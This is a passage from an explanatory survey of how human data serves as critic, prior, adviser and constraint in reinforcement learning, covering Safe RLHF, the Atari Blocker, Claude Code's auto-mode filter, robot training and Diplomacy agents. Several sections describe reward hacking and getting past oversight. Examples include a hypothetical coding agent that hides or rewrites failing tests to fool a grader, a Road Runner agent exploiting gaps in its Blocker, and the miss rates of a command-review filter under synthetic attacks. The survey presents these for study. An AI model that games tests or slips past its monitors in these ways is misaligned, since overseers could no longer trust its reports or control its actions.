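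Recent work tries to reduce the swings. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a quadratic term that makes the penalty weight respond smoothly to violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adjusts the weight with a type of controller engineers use to keep machines steady.

### Harm labels as a limit

Limiting harm requires a way to measure it, which Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) built from human labels in *Safe RLHF* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Crowdworkers marked each reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the safety labels and harmlessness rankings.

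Ordinary preference scores only rank replies, so Dai and colleagues used the safety labels to compare every reply with an imaginary borderline reply whose cost is zero:

P(reply y to prompt x is harmful) = σ( C(x,y) )

A cost of 3 means a 95% chance that people would call the reply harmful, and a cost of −3 means a 5% chance. Training maximised helpfulness and used a multiplier to keep the average cost below a threshold.

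Dai and colleagues applied this to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds. The share of replies to the test prompts that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model as more helpful. Part of this improvement came from fresh labels in each round and from prompts, added in the later rounds, that researchers had used to elicit harmful replies. A comparison with seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100, better isolates the multiplier's effect. Extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights did worse than the multiplier, according to GPT-4's judgements.

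Crowdworkers also agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness (69.0% of the time) and safety (66.5%) separately than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%).

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every reply to have a cost of at most zero, but they limited the average instead because the stricter version was hard to train. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) show in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that a policy can meet the average limit and still give harmful replies. If one reply has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which is within the limit even though the second reply is harmful. They trained a model whose average cost already met the limit while nearly half its replies were unsafe, and further training under that limit didn't make it safer.

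The proposed remedy replaces each cost with max(C, 0), so a very safe reply can no longer offset a harmful one. The two replies then have an average cost of 2.5, and the policy fails the constraint. Training on this rectified cost reduced the number of unsafe replies.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds a probabilistic guarantee. But this guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, which can be wrong. In the third round, Dai and colleagues' cost model misclassified about 14% of test replies. If harmful replies earn more reward, training pushes the policy toward the ones that the cost model scores as safe.

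### Stopping at a target score

Moskovitz and colleagues used limits to tackle over-optimisation. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations, and gave each reply two scores, for how closely it matched a human reply in wording and in intent. They used an average of other text metrics as the true reward. As either score rose, this average rose and then fell, at a turning point they call the proxy point.

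The best method keeps the agent as close as possible to the original model, subject to the constraint that each score reaches its proxy point and stops there. This gave better results than the usual approach of maximising a weighted sum of the scores with a KL penalty, and it remained more stable when training ran three times as long. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results, so developers need some access to the true reward to set them. The experiment used automatic text metrics throughout, so it doesn't show how well people could set targets for a reward model trained on human judgements.

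A target for the average score can also hide rare exploits. Suppose the target in the three-action example is 2, chosen to match B's accurate score. The policy closest to the reference policy with an average proxy reward of 2 takes A 73% of the time, B 18% and C 9%. Its true reward is 0.17, well below the reference policy's 1.10.

### Limits inferred from demonstrations

People often obey limits that they never write down. Inverse constraint learning can infer such limits by comparing the expert's behaviour with that of a reward-maximising learner, as in the warehouse example. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) gives the central step as choosing the constraint function that best separates the learner π from the expert π_E:

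ĉ = the c that maximises J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)

J(π, c) is the total cost that policy π incurs under c.

A constraint learned from an expert's demonstrations is not necessarily the rule the expert followed. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) uses the example of avoiding a tree. The method learns the region from which the expert could no longer avoid hitting the tree, which is larger than the tree itself. That region depends on how fast the expert's vehicle can turn or brake, so it could be too small for a heavier vehicle.

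Constraints are harder to infer when experts want different things. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) criticises earlier methods for assuming a single type of expert with a fully known reward. Its method groups demonstrations by the preferences they suggest, then learns a separate reward for each group and one set of constraints for all groups. In the warehouse, this could help distinguish one operator's preference for wide aisles from a rule against crossing the loading bay.

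### Written rules and their graders

Stating a rule removes the need to infer it. A program can check some rules exactly, such as a limit on a reply's length, but most need interpretation, and developers increasingly use language models for this. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), language models predict a cost from a written constraint and the agent's situation, and a Lagrangian method keeps the total below a set limit. The method never uses the true cost, in training or evaluation.

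A rule enforced by a learned grader becomes another learned score. Suppose the rule is "do not remove failing tests", and a grader estimates the chance that an edit breaks it. An agent that moves the tests to a folder the test program ignores might get a low estimate. Training would then encourage this edit as much as a real fix, and the measured violations would stay within the allowed limit. Clearer wording might help the grader, but the agent would still be trained on the grader's output, not on the rule.

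The word "constraint" can also describe an ordinary reward. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) calls its rules on format, length and diversity hard constraints, but applies them as a reward of 1 if a reply satisfies all three and 0 otherwise. Training makes violations less likely, but the finished model can still break the rules.

### Blocking actions before they happen

A hard block checks each proposed action and stops it if necessary. A perfect block rules out a bad action, whereas a quantilizer only limits how much more likely the action can become. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017) tested whether people could provide such a block while an agent learned three Atari games. For about 4.5 hours per game, a researcher watched every frame, replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones and penalized the agent for trying them. A classifier called the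 Blocker was trained on these decisions and then took over permanently.

The researchers defined the catastrophes themselves. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other agents, including an agent that had been rewarded for causing them.

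Saunders and colleagues also trained agents with large penalties for catastrophes but no blocking, and these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. Even after an ordinary agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The agent kept forgetting the penalty because it had stopped receiving it, whereas a block still works when the agent forgets.

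Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment lets the agent replay the first level, where it scores more points. An early Blocker kept deaths low for 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait in the top right corner for its pursuer to kill it. The Blocker failed to recognise this, and the death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the Blocker, which reduced deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

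They also estimated the human labour required:

time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples, or about 4.4 hours. An agent that already avoided catastrophes would attempt one about once in every 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. The safeguard therefore takes longer to train when the agent is safer. The three games were also favourable cases, because a person could avert each catastrophe at the last moment. Someone watching a car that is already going too fast for a bend may have no safe action left to substitute.

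### Filters for agents in use

Anthropic now uses a similar arrangement for its programming agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that reviews risky commands before they run. The limits it enforces come from more than 20 written rules, such as one against mass deletion of cloud storage, and from what the user has authorised. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick filter checks each command first, and a slower check with written reasoning reviews those it flags.

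| Filter | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The overeager actions are those in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. There were only 52 of them, so the 17% is a rough figure. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting its history.

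After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user. This limit matters because each retry gives the agent another chance to get through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time.

The filter does well compared with ordinary human review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine permission requests. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the filter blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects, but real users also approve 97% of permission requests.

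Deliberate attacks reveal gaps that routine use may not. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the filter in response. The share of attacks the filter missed, counting some that Anthropic had not seen, fell from 12% to 7%. The filter is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to outside services, even if the user asks. To take those actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

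In robotics, *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a separate agent to decide when to take over from a robot, how to correct it and when to hand back control. A person remains available as a last resort.

### The action that nobody listed

Suppose the coding agent has a fourth option, D, which keeps the failing tests but rewrites them so that they always pass. D has a proxy reward of 9.9 and a true reward of −10.

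| Rule | Action chosen | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | C | −10 |
| C forbidden | D | −10 |
| C and D forbidden | B | 2 |
| Only A and B allowed | B | 2 |
| Only A allowed | A | 1 |

Forbidding C achieves nothing here, because the agent switches to D, the next-best action under the proxy. A Lagrangian method would hide this failure. Once the multiplier rises just above 0.1, the agent prefers D to C and measured violations drop to zero, so the constraint appears to hold. If the multiplier settles at a surprisingly low value, that may be a sign that the agent has found a substitute for the forbidden action.

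Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that this problem is predictable. In its example, programmers forbid an AI that maximises human happiness from giving people heroin, so it turns to cocaine, then to drugs the programmers hadn't listed, then to paying people to administer the drugs. The argument applies only if the agent searches for high-scoring options, the domain is too rich for people to list every bad option, and the goal doesn't fully capture what they value. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that penalising a behaviour has much the same effect as banning it.

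A commenter on the Arbital page agreed with the basic point but doubted that it was a separate problem, because they thought maximising a flawed goal with a list of exceptions looked so hopeless that sensible developers would choose another design. But the Road Runner agent was built in roughly this way. It maximised its game score subject to a filter, and found a way to die that the filter's training examples didn't cover.

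Describing the forbidden effect works better than naming the action. For example, developers could rule out both C and D by requiring the original tests to pass, using a copy that the agent can't edit. The agent could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Arbital therefore recommends whitelists, which permit only approved kinds of action and so exclude bad options that nobody has thought of.

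### What cautious limits cost

Whitelists also exclude good options that nobody has thought of. In the table, a developer who trusts only A gets a true reward of 1, which is less than the reference policy earns without training. Claude Code's original default settings had a similar drawback. The user had to approve every file edit and shell command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this kept people from starting a large task and walking away.

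Anthropic's filters involve the same tradeoff, since the full system blocks fewer harmless actions than the quick filter but misses more dangerous ones. When a filter blocks a harmless action, the agent may only need to retry if it can find another way to proceed.

Blocking does not always slow learning. In the Atari experiments, agents with a Blocker improved faster and scored much higher than those that only received penalties. Saunders and colleagues started with a very low threshold, at which the Blocker blocked many safe actions, and raised the threshold until the agent could learn the game.

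Constraints are harder to satisfy together than alone. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a simulated agent could satisfy each of several constraints alone, but made much less progress on its main task when all of them applied. Treating success at the task as another constraint helped, because it kept pushing the agent toward the goal while it looked for a policy that satisfied the others. When the agent was given an impossible constraint, never touching the ground, the multiplier on that constraint kept growing, the policy updates grew with it, and performance collapsed. Rescaling the multipliers so that they couldn't dominate the update addressed this instability, but the agent still couldn't satisfy the constraint.

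## What happens when the roles are combined?

Most working systems use human data in several roles at once. A robot may start from demonstrations, receive corrections while it practises, and learn from people's judgments of whether each attempt succeeded. If it improves, any of these could be the cause. Isolating the effect of one role requires keeping the human data fixed and changing only how training uses it, which few comparisons do.

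### Demonstrations, verdicts and corrections in one robot

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) describes RECAP, a method the robotics company Physical Intelligence used to train robot arms to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands.

RECAP begins with tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations on many tasks and robots. It uses them to train the policy and a value function (a critic in the actor-critic sense). The reward is simple:

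- −1 for each step
- 0 at the end of a successful attempt
- a large penalty at the end of a failed one

People's verdicts on which attempts succeeded fill the critic role. In an attempt that will succeed, the value of a situation is minus the number of steps left.

Suppose the value function predicts that the task will take 400 more steps and, 50 steps later, predicts 330. The robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50, so the advantage of its actions is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20. If the advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task, the algorithm labels the action "Advantage: positive" in the training data, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to predict all the recorded actions from the situation and the label. When the robot is deployed, the policy always receives the positive label, so it favours the kinds of action that led to faster progress.

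For each new task, training then goes through these steps:

1. Fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of the task, all labelled positive. This is ordinary imitation.
2. Let the robot attempt the task, sometimes with an operator who takes over when it goes wrong. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Retrain the value function on all the data for the task and recompute the labels.
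4. Retrain the policy with the new labels, and return to step 2.

Both networks restart from their original pre-trained versions in each round, which Amin and colleagues found useful for avoiding drift.

RECAP always labels the operator's corrections as positive, whatever the value function predicts. It therefore trains the policy to imitate corrections, as DAgger does, but labels the robot's own actions by their results.

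RECAP has no explicit KL penalty, but the labels also keep the policy close to its data. A policy that learned the labels perfectly would choose among the positive actions in the same proportions as the data, as a quantilizer does. Here the reference policy is the mixture of people and earlier versions of the robot that produced the data.

In the three-action example, a threshold of zero would make B and C positive, so the policy would match the 0.1-quantilizer and take C once in a thousand attempts. But this protection can weaken as the reference policy changes. If the second round used only data from the new policy, the average proxy reward would be 2.008. B would then be just below average, leaving only C positive. RECAP keeps its older data, which would delay this.

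### What practice adds

Amin and colleagues compared the final robots with versions trained only on demonstrations. Adding data from the robot's own attempts more than doubled successful completions per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final robots succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry. With T-shirts and shorts, the robot already succeeded nearly every time after training on demonstrations, but practice made it faster.

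This comparison changes several things at once, because the new data included the robot's own attempts, people's verdicts and, on some tasks, corrections. Two experiments used no corrections. In one, the robots made 300 attempts per round at folding T-shirts and shorts, and completions per hour rose by 50% over two rounds. In the other, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. So practice with verdicts can work without corrections, at least once demonstrations have produced a competent policy.

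Each round of box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with interventions. Completions per hour fell after the first round and then doubled in the second, so a developer who stopped after one round would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Amin and colleagues also trained a robot without the unaided attempts, using only demonstrations and corrections. On T-shirts and shorts, it did worse than a robot trained on all the data. Having less data may explain some of this loss. They report that whether corrections or unaided attempts helped more depended on the task, and that using both generally worked best.

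Physical Intelligence's public summary, *π*0.6* (2025), explains why corrections alone aren't enough. Corrections work best for obvious mistakes, and they depend on the operator stepping in at the right time and then acting well. An earlier version of the paper, *π*0.6* (2025), adds that even experts can't use corrections to improve subtler qualities such as overall speed.

How an algorithm uses the data also matters. Amin and colleagues applied two standard methods to the same robot data. One imitates actions in proportion to how good they seem, and the other is PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. Both performed far worse than RECAP and showed little improvement over the version trained from demonstrations, so testing only these methods would have suggested that practice was almost useless.

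### How much should a correction count?

Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always act optimally and that taking over can disrupt the task. They label every correction positive, but don't report comparing this with using labels from the value function. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops, also labels every correction positive.

An older system, HIL-SERL, uses learned values to make this judgement. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) first collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes an operator around five minutes. They train a classifier on these examples to provide the reward. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations and watches the robot practise, taking control with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck.

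The system keeps demonstrations and corrections in one store, and the robot's own experience and the same corrections in another. Every training batch draws equally from both, so at least half of it is human actions however long the robot practises. The algorithm uses these actions to estimate Q, the return that follows each action. It doesn't require the policy to copy them, so a clumsy correction can teach the robot what to avoid.

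HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of 12 tasks, such as inserting a memory card and fitting part of a car dashboard. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours, except for the timing belt task, which took 6 hours.

On ten of these tasks, Luo and colleagues also trained an imitator with HG-DAgger, using as many demonstrations and practice episodes as HIL-SERL had and about as many corrections. The imitator succeeded 54% of the time on average and took 10.2 seconds per task, compared with 100% and 5.6 seconds for HIL-SERL. Discounting explains part of the difference in speed, because it rewards HIL-SERL for finishing faster than its operator, while imitation training has no such reward.

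This comparison nearly isolates the effect of role, since similar human actions served as examples to copy in one case and as evidence about returns in the other. It isn't exact because HIL-SERL also had the success classifier, which required extra human data, and the operator corrected different mistakes in each case.

Combining the roles can make the value function too optimistic about situations that succeeded only because a person rescued the robot. Luo and colleagues warn against long interventions that carry the robot all the way to success, because they have this effect early in training. RECAP could have the same problem, since its value function also learns from attempts that include corrections. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

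### Do demonstrations replace corrections?

Luo and colleagues also removed parts of the system and tried other ways of using demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of trials that succeeded.

| Training | Demonstrations | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 200 | 12 | 35 | 46 |
| Reinforcement learning, no demonstrations or corrections | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
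| Reinforcement learning, no corrections | 200 | 48 | 0 | 100 |
| HIL-SERL | 20–30 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| IBRL | 200 | 75 | 0 | 95 |
| Residual RL | 200 | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| DAPG | 200 | 8 | 18 | 72 |

The version without corrections had about ten times as many demonstrations as HIL-SERL, yet it failed every time on the dashboard task and about half the time on the memory card task. Corrections therefore provided a benefit that more demonstrations did not. The flipping task offers little evidence about the value of corrections, because Luo and colleagues considered interventions difficult and undesirable there.

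The last three methods tie the agent more closely to the demonstrations, much as a prior does. IBRL mixes an imitation policy with one trained by RL, residual RL learns adjustments to an imitation policy, and DAPG pulls the agent's actions towards the demonstrated ones. Luo and colleagues attribute these methods' weak results to this dependence, since imitation alone did badly on the precise tasks.

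That is plausible, but comparing these methods with HIL-SERL doesn't isolate the effect, because HIL-SERL had corrections and they didn't. A fairer baseline is reinforcement learning with the same number of demonstrations and no corrections. IBRL beat that baseline on the memory card task, DAPG beat it on the dashboard task, and residual RL didn't beat it on any task. The results show that staying close to an imitator can't make up for missing corrections, but not that it generally hurts.

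### Conventions that self-play can't discover

In these robot systems, demonstrations mainly give the robot a workable starting point for practice. A prior that lasts beyond the start of training is also useful when an agent has to cooperate with people, because even a perfect reward doesn't specify what those people will expect.

Suppose two allies have to attack the same province at the same moment without talking, and either of two provinces would do. Agents trained by self-play, meaning games against copies of themselves, settle on one by chance. If nine in ten people choose the northern province and the agent has learned to choose the southern one, its joint attack with a human ally works one time in ten. More self-play wouldn't help, because the agent already coordinates perfectly with its copies.

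In the board game Diplomacy, seven players reveal their orders simultaneously, and a player who supports an ally's attack has to name the exact move. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) presents DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human data. In a two-player version, which leaves no room for alliances, DORA averaged 87% of the available points in 26 games against top human players.

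In the seven-player game, by contrast, one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games, averaged 11.0%, below the 14.3% that equal players would average. One SearchBot among six DORAs averaged 1.1%. A single DORA also did poorly among six copies of a DORA from a separate training run, scoring 7.5% in one arrangement and 3.2% in the reverse. Each run had apparently learned to play well by its own conventions.

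Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, add human conventions as a prior. Their method, piKL, chooses moves to maximise

expected score − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

where τ is a policy trained to imitate human players. As with other KL-regularised objectives, the solution multiplies each move's probability under τ by exp(expected score/λ). The search also has to predict the other players' moves, and it assumes they too stay near τ.

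With a weak human prior (λ = 0.001), a gain of 0.05 in expected score multiplies a move's odds by e⁵⁰, so the agent almost always takes a clearly better move. A gain of 0.001 multiplies the odds by only 2.7, which the human prior can easily outweigh. A weak prior therefore matters mostly when several moves are about equally good, which is also when conventions matter.

Jacob and colleagues found that a weak prior helped the agent play better. With λ = 0.001, piKL scored about 5% more than search without a penalty against six copies of the imitator, and was about 6% better at predicting human moves. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much as pure imitation. In chess, adding search to a model that imitated strong amateurs raised the share of their moves it predicted from 53.2% to 54.3%, perhaps because the players plan ahead too.

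### Starting from people or staying near them

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended piKL to self-play training. Its agent, Diplodocus, models other players as varying in how closely they follow human habits, and its own play carries only a very weak penalty for departing from those habits. The paper compared Diplodocus with DNVI, an agent that starts from networks trained on human games but has no penalty for moving away from them.

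In games among a varied pool of AI agents, two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 29% and 28%, against 15% for DNVI and 13% for DORA. Because these agents also searched for moves in different ways, Bakhtin and colleagues ran another comparison in which all used the same search method. Diplodocus again scored far higher against human-like opponents. It also kept predicting human moves well throughout training, whereas DNVI drifted away from human play. This is good evidence that a human prior has benefits that a human starting point alone can't provide. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes a later method that likewise keeps the same human-imitation policy as its reference throughout training to prevent drift.

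Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an AI was playing but not which player it was. Each agent played 50 games.

| Agent | Use of human data | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Prior for all players | 27% | 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Prior for all players, weaker for some | 26% | 4 |
| BRBot | Model of the other players only | 23% | 4 |
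| DORA | None | 13% | 3 |

All three agents that used human data did much better than DORA, which supports the claim that self-play misses what human partners expect. The tournament doesn't show whether Diplodocus or BRBot is better, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, because the gap between them is no larger than the standard errors. It therefore remains unclear how much of the benefit in games with people comes from predicting the other players and how much from keeping the agent's own moves human-like. In the pool of AI agents, BRBot averaged only 18%, well behind Diplodocus.

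Three expert players also reviewed tournament games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

The game score in Diplomacy is the true reward, so this prior doesn't have to prevent reward hacking. The evidence that a weak prior is enough for coordination therefore doesn't apply to agents with flawed rewards, where a weak penalty would let the agent take action C.

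### The roles in a current language-model pipeline

Language-model developers combine even more sources. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report by the chip company NVIDIA, describes how it trained an open model with 120 billion parameters. After pre-training, the pipeline includes:

- supervised fine-tuning on examples of chat, reasoning, safe behaviour and agent tasks
- reinforcement learning with automatic checks, on tasks such as competitive programming and finding evidence in company filings
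- reinforcement learning from human feedback
- training of specialised teacher models, including one for alignment
- distillation, which combines the teachers' abilities in a single model

The distillation is "on-policy", meaning that the student model writes its own outputs and learns from the probabilities the teachers assign to each token. Like DAgger, this guides the learner in the situations it reaches, but the advisers are other models rather than a human.

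Models also replace people earlier in the process. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a larger model, names several other language models that wrote the examples of searching, using a terminal and fixing software. Models also wrote the safety examples, following a written policy matched to each prompt. NVIDIA used about 45,000 of these in English and translated them into six languages, which brought the total to about 135,000 after filtering. At this stage, the written rules therefore shape the examples the model imitates, rather than constraining the finished model.

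NVIDIA also uses a program to reject recorded coding runs that use certain version-control commands, such as pushing changes to a remote server, or that cycle endlessly between editing and testing. This limits the fine-tuning data but doesn't stop the finished agent from using those commands.

Human judgements enter more directly through the reward model, though they are often reused from earlier work. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a reward model on people's preferences between replies, together with synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the same data for a later model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, uses an existing reward model and collects no new human labels. The human feedback in such a pipeline can therefore come from people who never saw the new model's replies.

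When the roles are combined, each one's contribution to the result is hard to tell. Nemotron 3.5 Super's score of 51.78% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, reflects all its training stages together. NVIDIA tested one extra stage, training on code repositories and agents' work records, in a controlled comparison with identical fine-tuning afterwards. The stage raised the score on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, from 48.4% to 61.8% in one set-up. But the material mixed people's code with agents' runs, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of human data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that commercial pipelines also keep changing as developers update their preference data, safety policies and reward models.

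*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports a cleaner experiment. It starts from the finished model and applies reinforcement learning to one set of expert-written tasks at a time, keeping the test conditions the same. Training on software tasks raised the score on SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%. Training on long tool-use tasks changed how the model approached office work. The share of test tasks in which it never opened the inbox or the messaging app Slack fell from 74.3% to 41.2%.

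These experiments isolate what each set of tasks adds as a source of reward. They make comparisons only with the original model, so they don't show whether the same experts would have taught it more by demonstrating the tasks or correcting its attempts.

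## Which role carries over best to new situations?

The teams in the previous section mostly tested their robots on tasks the robots had practised. When a robot has to work in an unfamiliar building, no role is best in every respect. Reward-based training often produces behaviour that adapts well, but it can also teach the robot to pursue the wrong goal or to cheat. Training by imitation can produce behaviour that adapts about as well if the examples are varied enough.

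### Signal, behaviour and protection

When a warehouse robot moves to a new site, the human signal carries over if the reward model, imitation policy or rule still reflects what people want there. The robot's behaviour carries over if it can still find its way and deliver boxes, and the protection carries over if whatever prevented harm at the old site still does. The behaviour can carry over without the protection, as when the robot drives well but a filter trained on yellow hazard markings misses the red ones used at the new site.

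| Role | What has to hold in the new situation |
|---|---|
| Critic | The learned reward still ranks outcomes as people would, and the policy still pursues what it measures |
| Prior | The reference policy still favours actions a person would take |
| Advisor | The agent recognises that it needs help, and the adviser knows what to do |
| Constraint | The rule, or the classifier that applies it, still recognises what it should forbid |

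The usual argument for the critic role is that goals change less than methods. The best route for delivering a box differs between buildings, but people in each building want the box to arrive undamaged. A reward that captured this goal would let the robot learn a new route, while a policy cloned from human data can only copy the old routes. The argument fails if the reward captured something else, such as keeping to the east aisle.

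A limit that a program checks exactly, such as a maximum speed, carries over to a new site without any prediction from data. But the limit may be wrong there, since a speed that is safe on dry concrete can be too fast on ice.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning under changed rules

The best-known comparison is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They started with a fine-tuned 11-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, then trained it further with either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL), using equal computation for each.

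In one task, the model had to combine four playing cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, it followed directions through city streets, using compass directions in training and words such as "left" in the test. Chu and colleagues also changed the visual input, from black cards in training to red ones in the test and from New York to other cities. The table gives success rates, except in the two rows on direction words, which give the percentage of single steps that were correct.

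| Change in the test | Starting model | After RL | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card values, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Direction words, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Direction words, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| City | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

In every case, RL helped and further fine-tuning hurt. RL's gains on new card values were small, though, and depended on letting the model retry after a program commented on its answer. RL improved the score on new card values by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking and by 0.5 points with one.

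RL also needed imitation to get started. Without initial fine-tuning, every run on the text card game failed because the program couldn't score the model's rambling answers. But with too much fine-tuning, the model overfit to the old rule, and RL couldn't restore its performance on new ones.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) traced much of the failure to training prompts that never changed. They repeated the card experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A model fine-tuned with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" scored zero when the prompt replaced them with numbers. When the scoring program accepted only the old words, the model succeeded 93% of the time with the same new prompt. It could still solve the puzzle, but it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that had stayed the same during training.

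Varying the command names during training fixed this. Adding worked reasoning to the demonstrations also helped on harder puzzles. The table gives one model's success rates as percentages.

| Training | Original puzzles | Numbers as commands | Two boxes | Two boxes, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 35 | 19 |
| Answers, varied commands | 91 | 89 | 33 | 9 |
| Reasoning, fixed commands | 100 | 80 | 57 | 28 |
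| Reasoning, varied commands | 100 | 98 | 58 | 40 |
| RL after brief fine-tuning | 90 | 69 | 36 | 10 |

Lin and colleagues chose the best version of each model by its average score on these tests, which inflates the scores of all the methods. The demonstrations with reasoning came from a model already trained with RL on the same puzzles, so the imitating model was copying solutions that RL had helped to find.

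The amount of data matters too. RL typically uses several attempts at each problem, while many fine-tuning experiments use only one solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained models on mathematics and tested them on twelve other kinds of reasoning. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem scored lower than RL, but fine-tuning on as many attempts as RL had used, about 138,000, matched it. Fine-tuning on a mixture of 90% attempts from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model did better than RL.

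Hou and colleagues' explanation is that larger datasets include more rare solution methods, some of which work on other problems. By the same reasoning, recording several routes per delivery instead of one would probably give a robot more to draw on in a new building.

### When abilities carry over and safeguards don't

Fine-tuning can also look worse than it is if training stops early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 20,480 mathematics solutions with long reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model's scores on other subjects had improved little or fallen. After eight passes, its coding score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% and its score on graduate-level science questions from 44.1% to 63.3%.

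A language model wrote those solutions. Training on human solutions to the same problems, which were often short or skipped steps, lowered the coding score to 20.4%. Training on the model's answers without the long reasoning raised the score slightly from the same baseline, to 40.3%. Poor demonstrations can therefore make imitation seem unable to generalise. The learner's strength also matters: a model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or nothing from the long solutions that helped the larger one.

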